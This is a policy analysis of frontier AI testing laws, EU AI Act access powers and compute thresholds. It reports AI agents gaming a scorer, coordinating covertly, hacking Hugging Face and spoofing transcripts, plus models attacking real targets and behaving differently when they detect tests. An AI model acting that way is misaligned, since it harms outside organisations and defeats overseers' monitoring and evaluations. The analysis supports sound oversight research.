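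California's and New York's frontier safety laws are similar, and neither expressly lets officials demand access to a model. A federal testing law would therefore add a power that the states lack without needing to override state law, which weakens the complaint about a patchwork. Conflicts could arise later if states began to require their own tests. A federal law could address this by requiring states to accept a federal test result where it answers the same question, while leaving them free to require tests on other questions. Maloy, the only Republican behind any of the three bills, made a point of leaving room for Utah's own safeguards.

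### Companies, their critics and the charge of regulatory capture

Anthropic's position changed during the autumn. In October, Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that the company had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the bill would require independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department to assess developers and their models periodically. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Evaluators who found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment.

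The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Anthropic took similar figures from state laws such as California's SB 53, which use them mainly to define what a company must plan for and report.

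The word "imminent" is the main difficulty. If testers found that a model could guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen, they would probably not know of anyone who planned to use it that way. Anthropic, or any other developer, could then argue that the risk was serious but not imminent. Testing would lose much of its purpose if it could support a block only when an attack was already likely.

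In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) called Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it already was. The draft would also have preempted some state laws. A spokesperson told Politico that it reflected "sensible policies" Anthropic had promoted since June, but after the backlash the company said it would revise the bill, as Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

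Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for considerably more in his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and government power to block risky training. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor, so that evaluators could first look for hidden faults it might pass on. He opposes a general pause in AI development.

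David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", according to a December Axios report, *AI leaders beg*. The term describes companies shaping regulation to their own advantage, often by supporting rules that smaller competitors can't afford. The criticism has some merit because a leading developer can pay for a compliance department and survive a 90-day delay more easily than a challenger running out of money, and companies with the best models would have a say in how the government measured danger.

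The October draft is better evidence for the charge than the November essay, because it would have narrowed the government's power over Anthropic itself. Amodei's later plan would let officials interrupt the company's most valuable work. That plan could still hurt competitors more, but the way to address this is to apply the rules only to developers near the frontier and keep companies from choosing the standards. Sacks's objection is stronger against private bargaining over the text than against compulsory testing itself.

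Many safety advocates are also suspicious of companies but draw the opposite conclusion. On 16 September a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports and the conservative Institute for Family Studies wrote to the Senate to ask for binding safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits and a national minimum that states could exceed. They called this the "minimum threshold" for a federal law. SAFE appears to meet it, but the revised FRONTIER Act falls short because it has no binding standards. Anthropic's October draft failed on state law as well.

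### A licence before release or a power to block

The difference between MONITOR and a bill with only a blocking power matters most when the regulator is slow, because MONITOR keeps a model off the market until the government approves it, whereas the other bill lets the model go on sale unless the government acts.

Suppose that five developers each finish six models a year, and that a government team needs 20 working days to review one. Two teams can review about 25 of the 30 models each year. Under a licensing system, this shortage of staff hurts developers, because the other five models have to wait and the queue grows each year. Under a blocking power, it hurts the public instead, because those five go on sale without a full review.

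A deadline can make licensing almost the same as compulsory testing without a veto. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework that requires CAISI to evaluate each model before release but doesn't let it block one. If CAISI runs out of time, the developer may release the model anyway. The institute concludes that the requirement binds only as far as CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up. A licence that the law granted automatically after 45 days would have the same limit. But without a deadline, officials could stop a model indefinitely by doing nothing, and the developer would have no decision to challenge.

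Licensing also puts the burden of proof on the applicant, which has to show that its model is safe enough. The applicant holds most of the evidence. Under a blocking power, officials have to show that a model is too dangerous, which is hard if the company has given them little access. Compulsory testing therefore matters more for a blocking power than for licensing, because a developer that wants approval already has a reason to cooperate.

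Critics of licensing usually object that it gives politicians power over every product a company makes. An administration could delay one developer's application and quickly approve another's. The informal approvals of summer 2026 had the same fault, and a government can also misuse a power to stop models. Clear standards, written reasons for decisions and quick access to a court would help under either licensing or a power to stop models. MONITOR's approval requirement could even protect a developer that the administration disliked, if the law required officials to approve any model that met the criteria.

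A licence is easiest to justify for a model whose weights the developer intends to publish, because no later order can recover all the copies. For a model that stays on the company's servers, a power to block or withdraw it may be enough if the model is tested first and the regulator can act within hours. Representative Ted Lieu's bipartisan bill from July would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Such an order could limit the damage from a hosted model, but it is a poor substitute for finding the danger earlier.

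### SAFE's 18-month wait

Most of SAFE's measures would take effect 18 months after the bill became law. Only the Commerce Secretary's emergency power to halt a model would start almost immediately.

Some delay is reasonable because CAISI would have to hire evaluators, agree on tests and write standards clear enough for a court to apply, and companies would need time to prepare. The EU began enforcement a year after developers' duties took effect. But a law passed in June 2025 with an 18-month delay would only now be taking effect, after all the events that led Congress to write these bills, from the release of Mythos to the attack on Hugging Face.

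The order in which the powers start is a bigger problem than the length of the wait. For a year and a half, the Commerce Secretary could halt a model but would not have SAFE's evaluators to establish whether it was dangerous. The government was in much the same position in June 2026. Developers would probably also show CAISI less under their voluntary agreements during that year and a half, since anything they shared might lead to an order to halt a model.

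Congress could avoid this by making access compulsory early and setting the standards later. CAISI could begin with the few companies that have signed agreements, using the tests it already runs, and expand as it hires more people. The 90-day deadline in the Hawley and Blumenthal bill may be too short for a department new to the task to set up a complete programme, but it is a more realistic target for establishing a legal right to access the models.

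## How much access a tester needs

Even with a legal right of access, how much a tester can learn depends on the kind of access. A tester who can only type questions into a model sees only its answers, but reading its internal states may also reveal that it detected the test. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) made the first full case for deeper access, and its vocabulary is now standard.

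Black-box access lets a tester send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word. White-box access gives the tester full access to the model, including its weights and activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input), and the ability to fine-tune it (train it further). Casper and colleagues add "outside-the-box" access, which covers information and materials related to the model, such as training data, source code and the company's own test results. When they wrote, the known outside audits of leading models had relied on black-box access and a few documents.

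### From the public API to the company's records

Testers now ask for access in finer levels than these. The levels run roughly from shallow to deep, but a tester may get a later one without the earlier ones.

| Access | What a tester can find out | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Public API | What an ordinary user can get the product to do | What the model would do without its safeguards |
| API without rate limits or safety filters | What the model itself does, and how often, over thousands of runs | Why it does it |
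| Visible reasoning | The reasons the model writes down, including any suspicion of a test | Reasons it does not write down |
| Version without refusal training | How well the model performs tasks it would normally refuse | What further training could add |
| Fine-tuning | Which dangerous abilities someone could bring out by retraining the model | What the model represents internally while its answers look harmless |
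| Activations and weights | Whether internal states point to a recognised test or a hidden aim, and whether changing them changes behaviour | How the behaviour arose and what the model has done in real use |
| Training records, logs and staff | How the developer trained and tested the model, and what happened in past runs | How the model would act in conditions that nobody has recorded |

A public API is the right way to test the product that customers use, but it does little to explain the results. If a chatbot declines to write malware, the tester cannot tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked the answer.

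Switching off a model's safeguards can change a test's result. Mythos 5 was running without its usual cyber safeguards when it acted against real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs in UK AISI's July 2026 tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). With the safeguards on, the testers might have seen only blocked requests. A regulator needs results with and without safeguards, because the result without them overstates the danger to the public when taken alone.

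Even without a filter, testers cannot see why a model acted as it did unless they can read its reasoning. The coding agent from Corvane, the invented developer, left its practice network in 9 of 300 runs, and the output would look identical under two different explanations. The agent may have written in its reasoning each time that the outside network must be part of the exercise, in which case it is bad at judging its surroundings. Or it may have written that the network was real and that it would go ahead anyway, which is worse and probably needs a different fix.

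Developers also train models to decline dangerous requests, and removing the filters does not undo this training. Testers who want to measure what a model could do if it didn't refuse therefore ask for a version that never had the training. By fine-tuning the model, testers can learn what others could train it to do. Customers are sometimes allowed to fine-tune a model, and a thief with the weights could do so without restriction.

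Testers with access to a model's internals can calculate which wording is most likely to defeat a safeguard, instead of guessing at prompts. They do this using gradients, which measure how a small change to an input would change the output. Such testing does not require officials to take the weights. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which testers can run any process they like on the model but cannot copy it.

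Even a tester who has the model's weights cannot use them to read the safety team's unpublished results or see what the model did last month. An investigator needs the company's records and staff to learn these things, and one who has the records may not need the model at all.

### What Article 2(2) reaches

Article 2(2) of the European Commission's implementing regulation lists six kinds of access: APIs, "internal access", source code, model weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and access to "inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model". It adds that access may include every level that the provider gives its own employees, and is not limited to those levels.

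That list covers most of the ladder. The ban on constraints that materially impede an evaluation can apply to rate limits and filters. The regulation does not mention visible reasoning, but the wording about employees should cover it, since developers' safety staff normally read it. The phrase about modifying the system state seems to cover experiments in which testers edit a model's reasoning or activations partway through a task. The regulation does not name fine-tuning either, but a tester could do it with the weights or with the same rights as the provider's engineers.

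The Commission's power to demand a version without refusal training is less clear. It can ask for one that already exists, because the company's employees use it. But if the company has never made one, the Commission would be asking it to build something, and Article 2(2) covers only access. Officials could instead demand the weights and remove the refusals themselves, but this would take longer and carry more security risk.

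Article 92 is least suited to obtaining training records or access to staff, because it concerns access to the model. The hosting infrastructure may hold some logs, but the natural way to get documents is a request for information under Article 91. A European investigation of an incident would therefore probably need both powers, since it could not rely on a model evaluation alone to reconstruct events.

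Article 2(3) protects the Commission's test questions, much as the Code of Practice protects those of outside evaluators. It lets the Commission require the provider to switch off logging that could track the Commission's use of the model, to the extent needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. But people also use logs to find out what went wrong in a test. If an agent escaped during an official evaluation with the provider's logging off, only the Commission's own logs could provide a full record, so its testers would have to keep good ones.

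### What METR learned at OpenAI

The best public example of an investigation based on records is the work on the Hugging Face attack by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August 2026. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

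In early July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data, the "flag", as proof. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of the programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they all installed software through the same internal repository. An agent with an impossible task found that it could leave messages there. About 1,200 agents used the repository as a message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July.

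Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags, but they did not submit them because they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained a flag the wrong way. METR understands that OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents could have just submitted the flags. Instead they organised projects to fool the scorer. On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet, and the next day agents managed to run their own code on Hugging Face's servers. Roughly 700 agents took part. They mainly hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs that would reveal how the scorer worked.

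That motive is the finding that most clearly depended on deep access. To Hugging Face, the break-in would probably have looked like an attempt to steal the answers. METR could tell otherwise because OpenAI gave it about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, along with the contents of the message board. METR also used this material to check its coverage. It took 100 random messages from the board, tried to trace each to the action that produced it, and concluded that its transcripts came from agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity.

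METR learned more as its access grew over three visits. OpenAI had planned on two days, and at first it supplied around 285 transcripts that it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit it supplied a further 1,196, some of which overlapped with the first set, selected by a simple search for use of the board. METR had thought that "PHASEONE", a term that kept appearing in the messages, was a stage in one of the agents' joint projects, but it turned out to be the name of an agent. That agent sent about a tenth of all the work assignments on the board in its active periods, so an investigation that ended after two days would have missed one of the main organisers.

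Even complete logs would not have been fully reliable, because the agents had developed a way to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. In one test, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". METR found clear signs of this tampering in at least 96 transcripts, all of it small in scale, but could not rule out subtler cases.

The investigators also lacked access to the most important model. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an unreleased model that OpenAI calls its "highly-persistent internal model". OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted this model after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either. METR could therefore read what the model had done but could not run it again, for example with only solvable tasks, to find out what had triggered its behaviour. The agreed questions also excluded how the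 behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

UK AISI, by contrast, could still use the model after its own incident. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, ran Mythos 5 in simulated copies of the original test. In its reasoning, the model often claimed on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Transcripts of the original runs alone could not have shown this discrepancy, because nobody had asked the model that question during those runs.

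Readers of the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* criticised its narrow scope and OpenAI's right to redact non-public information. One denied that the report was independent at all. That goes too far, because METR lists the report's gaps at length and writes that, except where noted, no redaction mattered to its conclusions. But METR also admits that it made some judgement calls with the aim of not discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future. An official with a legal power would not need an invitation, and might also have insisted on access to the missing model, if the law covered it. A right limited to whatever employees can use would not have helped here, which is a good reason for the words "not limited to" in Article 2(2).

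### Speed and volume

METR's visits also show how much a rate limit matters. OpenAI first let the team process 40 million tokens a minute (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word), then 180 million and finally 400 million. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. If the average was five million, one pass through all 1,300 would take 2.7 hours at the first limit and 16 minutes at the last, a big difference for a team with six days and many questions to answer.

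The team used roughly $400,000 in free credits, mostly to have OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts. This was an uncomfortable choice because copies of the same model made up about 5% of the attackers. METR found that the model's reports were often written from the point of view of the agents they described, and in one case did not make clear that an agent's action was plainly malicious. But METR thought the job would have been impossible in the time available without the model.

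The rarer the failure a regulator wants to rule out, the more trials the tester needs to run. If a model fails with probability *p* in each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. So a tester who sees no failures in *n* trials can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. Excluding a rate above 1 in 100 takes about 300 trials without a failure. Excluding a rate above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000, or 50 hours of testing at ten trials a minute.

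A tester who had the model for only a week, at one run a minute, could not rule out failures rarer than about 1 in 3,400. A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 still matters, because a company that launches 30,000 agents should expect three such failures, and a single agent set up the message board used to organise the Hugging Face attack.

The technical minimums that the Commission may set under Article 2(1) of the implementing regulation usefully treat latency and throughput separately. Throughput is the total amount of work the system handles per minute, and latency is the wait for each answer. An agent that takes 200 steps and waits 30 seconds at each needs 100 minutes, regardless of throughput. To complete ten runs a minute, the testers must keep 1,000 going at once. A provider could nominally meet a throughput target and still ruin the test by allowing only 50 simultaneous runs, so the Commission's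 decision would also need to address the number of simultaneous runs.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, but the Hugging Face agents did not act independently. Once one found working credentials, hundreds could use them. Thirty thousand clean runs by isolated agents would be weak evidence of how a thousand agents that can communicate would behave. A regulator concerned about this would have to test the agents together and count each group as one trial, which would make the test far more expensive.

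### When the model suspects a test

All these calculations assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in use. On 2 December 2026, UK AISI published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, which draws on its tests of unreleased models. In one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it follows its intended goals, in 96% of runs.

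The 96% of runs in which the model considers that it may be in a test can still be useful, because a model can raise the possibility and dismiss it, or behave the same way regardless. But testers lose their comparison group. Only about 12 of 300 runs would contain no thought of a test, and even if the model failed in none of those 12, testers could not rule out a failure rate of 20%. To collect 30,000 runs without the thought, a tester would need 750,000 in all, which would take 52 days at ten a minute. Even then, the model may have noticed the test in some of those runs without mentioning it.

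There is evidence that models can recognize a test without saying so. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) cites Anthropic's analysis of an earlier model, Mythos Preview. The model's written reasoning showed awareness of a test 0.8% of the time, while tools that read its activations found unwritten awareness 6.5% of the time. With a newer tool that translates activations into plain language, Anthropic found signs of awareness in 16% of the translations, although the model had never mentioned it.

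The clearest experiment on whether awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour comes from Apollo's work with OpenAI on o3. The researchers edited o3's reasoning partway through a task and let it continue. Removing passages about being tested raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such passages lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. (The starting rates differ, presumably because the team could only remove the passages from runs that already contained them.) A black-box tester could not have measured this effect. When Anthropic suppressed internal signals of test awareness in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, some kinds of misbehaviour also became more common.

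Apollo is an evaluator that wants more access, so it has an interest in the argument. But it has also discounted a reassuring result of its own. Although it found no egregious misbehaviour in early versions of Opus 4.6, the model's outputs expressed so much suspicion of being tested that Apollo thought its results provided little evidence. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes the passage reporting this from Anthropic's system card, the safety report that accompanies a model.

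UK AISI has also had difficulty establishing whether models behave differently when they know they are being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while acting as research assistants in a simulated AI company. It confirmed no sabotage, but the models could tell tests from real use. In later tests, neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 began any sabotage unprompted, but UK AISI said it could not rule out that they had behaved differently because they knew about the test.

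Behavioural tests are still useful when a model can tell it is being tested, because bad results remain informative. A model that writes a working exploit has the ability to do so, whether or not it detected the test. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model believes that the setting is simulated. Reassuring results lose most of their value, and those are the results a company wants before releasing a model.

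Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. Hsu and Arnesen's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (OpenAI, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose shifted its score substantially, in one direction if the stated purpose was correct and in the other if it was false. The models with the biggest gaps most often guessed the purpose wrongly. For instance, a model might mistake a test of caution for a test of persistence and continue despite a warning.

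That study needed records of real use, which only the developer had. But one of the more striking results of the autumn needed very little access. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the LessWrong user peralice (2026) took a task that tempts models to cheat and added one line to the prompt, saying that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls the result very tentative, as it came from a couple of days' work on a single task. It fits what Hsu and Arnesen found, since the added line revealed the test's purpose as well as its existence.

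Deep access does not always produce a clear answer either. In Anthropic's automated audits of Mythos 5.2, an investigator used interpretability tools to read the model's internal states, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of at least 6 meant that awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice the model made. 43% of transcripts scored that high, up from 32% for Opus 5. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company hardly estimates how these choices differed from what the model would otherwise have done. The objection is fair, because an official cannot correct the test results for the effect without knowing its size and direction.

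### Should deeper access need a stated reason?

The argument that testers need only API access predates these findings. While lobbying on the draft AI Act in 2021, Google told the EU that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as comparing inputs with outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Google had a point about source code, though, because most of what a model can do comes from its weights.

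*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access, which lets testers query a model without seeing its internals, as the minimum for an informative audit and examines when testers need more. Queries are easy to repeat, and the same test works on models with different designs, so a regulator can compare one company's models with another's. Querying also avoids some of the risks of deeper access, such as leaks.

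On this view, a regulator should start with the API and justify each step beyond it. API access would suit much of a regulator's routine work. Officials can use it to check whether a company's reported scores are accurate, whether its filters withstand known attacks and whether a novice could get dangerous help from the product. They can also measure most of the model's hacking skills if the filters are off and the rate limit isn't tight.

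The paper's other main argument, that black-box audit results are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice, is weaker now than it was in 2024. It was reasonable then for most models, but it is hard to maintain for a model whose cheating rate drops by four-fifths when a single line reveals what the test measures.

Apollo wants outside evaluators to get, at a minimum, the model's raw reasoning, the ability to fine-tune it, and versions with reduced safeguards. It says they should also get whatever the company's own testers used, unless the company can show that they don't need it. If a developer can suppress a model's awareness of being tested, outside evaluators should be able to do the same. Apollo also says evaluators must assume that this awareness always affects black-box results. Hsu and Arnesen's finding and the small change in Fable 5.1 suggest that this is too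 sweeping. The assumption is a sensible precaution in tests of deception, but there is less reason to make it when testing whether a filter blocks malware.

Access to visible reasoning is the hardest of these to refuse. It requires no copy of the weights, and testers have learned much of what they know about deliberate underperformance by reading it, as IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* notes. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, also credits it with helping to reveal whether a model detects that it is being tested and acts differently as a result. However, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than UK AISI had expected. If a law gave testers access only to written reasoning, they could therefore learn less from it each year.

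European law already requires the Commission to state the purpose of every access request and match the access to that purpose. How strong the justification must be is still unsettled. For fine-tuning access, a short factual reason should be enough, such as that the provider lets customers retrain the model. A demand for a copy of the weights should come with a stronger justification, including why testers could not do the same work on the provider's machines.

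A demand for activations is different, because often only the activations could confirm the suspicion behind it. If officials first had to show that a model was hiding something, they would almost never get access. They could instead cite general evidence that frontier models recognise tests and sometimes behave differently as a result, but that reason would apply to nearly every frontier model, so it would be simpler to grant access by default for tests of deception and loss of control.

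## Which models can be reached, and when

A regulator's legal right to inspect a model can depend on how large or capable the model is, whether the developer has released it, and where the developer does business.

### How large is large enough

Most laws sort models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. A developer can estimate it before training starts. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of weights by the number of tokens in the training data, and then by six. A model with 200 billion weights trained on 10 trillion tokens would need about 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

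Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", and therefore systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will, and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a smaller model with comparable capabilities or impact. Whether a model has 10,000 business users is only a factor the Commission considers in deciding whether to designate it, though *AI Regulation Draws Fire From EU AI Act Rules* (Mills, 2026) describes that figure as a second automatic trigger. The Commission may also evaluate smaller models, but only to check compliance with lighter duties.

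California's threshold is ten times higher. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the National Law Review, and New York's amended act uses the same number. California's count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards for good results.

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. That puts them below the American threshold. Public estimates had typically been too high. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user backslashN reports a clarification that the totals include reinforcement learning.

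SB 53 therefore does not seem to require Anthropic to publish a safety report for most of its 2026 models. Anthropic publishes such reports anyway, but a less willing company with equally efficient methods could choose not to. Anthropic probably still counts as a frontier developer, since one model above the threshold is enough to qualify. In a reply to backslashN, the user Vladimir_Nesov notes that the company's statement does not rule out that its most capable models, Mythos and Fable, exceeded the threshold. Europe's lower threshold probably covers most of the other models, but it may not cover all of them, because many used "considerably less" than 10²⁶.

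Better training methods also bring capable models below any fixed compute threshold. Vladimir_Nesov guesses that methods new in 2026 make each operation about three times as effective. If that happened every year, a capability that took 3 × 10²⁶ operations in 2026 would take 10²⁶ in 2027, about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in 2029, and less than the European threshold in 2030.

David Sacks, by contrast, objected in October that Anthropic's draft bill, which set its threshold at 10²⁵ operations, would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that in November he also argued that leading models use roughly 10²⁷ operations, about 100 times the bill's threshold. The worry about start-ups is reasonable, since cheaper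 chips will lead more of them to cross the threshold each year. But the comparison fits badly with Kaplan's figures, because a threshold near 10²⁷ would exempt most of the Claude models released in 2026.

A capability test would measure the danger more directly. The June executive order uses a classified test of hacking skill. But someone has to test a model to find out whether the law lets officials test it. If the developer runs that first test, it could do so badly, and a model that detects the test may underperform.

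OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that companies agree on limits based on pretraining loss (how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training) and other measurements. They would not pass a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in their ability to hack.

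Revenue is a better guide to whether a company can afford to comply than to whether its models are dangerous. California raised its revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million to address opponents' concerns, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Michigan's House Bill 4668 would instead cover anyone who spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model, according to the Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. Like the spending test in the July FRONTIER Act, this test would cover a laboratory without customers, but it will miss more models as training gets cheaper.

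Official designation can cover a small model that turns out to be surprisingly dangerous, but the process is slow because officials need evidence and the company can contest the decision. California's legislature considered letting the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers SB 53 covers. It settled for yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology, which should keep the law aimed at models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development" (*Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, Public.Law). The department set a deadline of 1 June 2026 for public comments on the definitions, six months before Anthropic published its figures.

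The European mix seems the best of these options. The compute threshold brings in most of the important models early and without argument, and designation can deal with the exceptions. This approach will work only if the Commission keeps the threshold up to date and is willing to designate models below it.

### Models that stay inside the company

A company may use a model for months before any customer does. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it, as Pistillo (2025) notes in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a legal analysis from Apollo Research.

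The AI Act does not mention internal deployment, a developer's use of a model inside the company. It applies to providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market. A provider does this when it first supplies a model there for distribution or use "in the course of a commercial activity", even free of charge. The ordinary meaning of "supply" suggests that someone outside the company receives the model. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". On this reading, a model that only the developer's staff use is not yet a general-purpose model in law, and the Commission has no power to evaluate it under Article 92.

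Pistillo gives the case for a broader reading. Another EU regulation defines "in the course of a commercial activity" to include use in a trader's own business. The Commission's guidelines also give a model "used for internal processes" as an example of placing on the market. But Pistillo concedes that this reading stretches the normal meaning of the words. It would also leave little difference between placing a product on the market and "putting into service", a separate term that the Act uses for AI systems but not models.

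Pistillo finds an argument based on AI systems more persuasive. A system is a model together with the components that make it useful, such as tools and permissions, and a company can put one into service "for own use in the Union". Under Recital 97, a provider that builds its own model into such a system has also placed the model on the market. A coding agent for the company's engineers would qualify, at least if some of them work in the EU, but it might not if only engineers in San Francisco can use it.

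The same recital exempts a model used for "purely internal processes" if these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. An agent that books meeting rooms would be exempt, but it is much harder to argue that an agent that writes the code for the company's next commercial model is inessential. Recitals help courts interpret a law but cannot override its articles, so neither side can safely rely on Recital 97 alone.

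The Act also has two exclusions for research. Article 2(6) exempts models and systems that a company develops and puts into service for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market or into service. Pistillo reconciles these provisions by reading the Act to exclude early testing but cover a model once staff start using it, unless they use it only for scientific research. A company that sells products would find the "sole purpose" condition hard to meet. Still, a developer could reserve a model for machine-learning research and argue that this is scientific research, even if the aim is a better product.

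In September 2026, Andrš applied the question to the Hugging Face attack in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*. OpenAI had disclosed that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the attack. Andrš argued that companies cannot assume that keeping a model in-house puts it outside the Act's scope.

Stan reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. This is doubtful for an entirely new model but probably right for a new version of one already on sale. The Commission's guidelines treat everything a provider builds from one large pretraining run as part of the same model's life cycle, and the duty to manage systemic risk applies throughout that cycle.

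California's SB 53 gives officials no access to models, but it clearly has rules on the internal use of models. These rules expressly cover the risk that a model circumvents oversight, according to JD Supra's *California SB 53*.

### Whether the Act covers the summer's hacks

In October 2026, Euronews raised the question of whether the Act covers the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. The answer depends heavily on the research exclusions, because neither company's agents were serving customers when they broke into other organisations' systems.

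The narrow reading favours the companies. The agents were taking part in tests, and Article 2(8) of the Act excludes testing before a model reaches the market. About 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack were copies of a model that OpenAI had never released. On this view, the Act regulates products, and an accident during testing does not make an experimental model a product. Hugging Face could still sue, and prosecutors could use computer crime laws.

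The broad reading starts with the other 5%, which were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Article 2(8) covers only what happens before a model is on the market, so it cannot protect later tests. OpenAI was moving GPT-5.6 from a limited to a wide release at about the time of the attack, so the exact date it reached European customers could matter. The Anthropic case also depends on whether the models involved were on the EU market when the tests took place.

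Article 2(8) also does not exclude "testing in real world conditions", but that description fits the agents' activity poorly, although they did reach real computers. The Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, whereas OpenAI meant its agents to stay isolated. A better argument would be that OpenAI's staff were already using the unreleased model in their daily work, because Pistillo's reasoning about internal systems might then apply. The public evidence does not establish that they were.

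The Commission has acted as though it has jurisdiction, and both companies have answered its requests for information. But answering is easier than fighting the requests in court, so the companies concede little by cooperating. The Commission appears to have a good case for models already on the EU market and a much weaker one for OpenAI's unreleased model. Even if it wins, it could therefore establish its authority over only about one in twenty of the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

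### When to test

A legislature that wanted to settle the question could name the moments at which officials get access.

| Time of access | What it catches | What it misses | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before public release | Dangerous abilities and weak safeguards in the version customers will get | Theft, escape or sabotage while only staff use the model | Up to the length of the test, less if it overlaps with the company's own |
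| Before internal use | A model that might escape or undermine the company's work | Accidents in training and early tests, and risks from tools added later | Holds up research as well as products |
| At fixed intervals | Gradual changes, retraining and loosened safeguards | Harm that starts and ends between visits | None by itself, though it takes up staff time |
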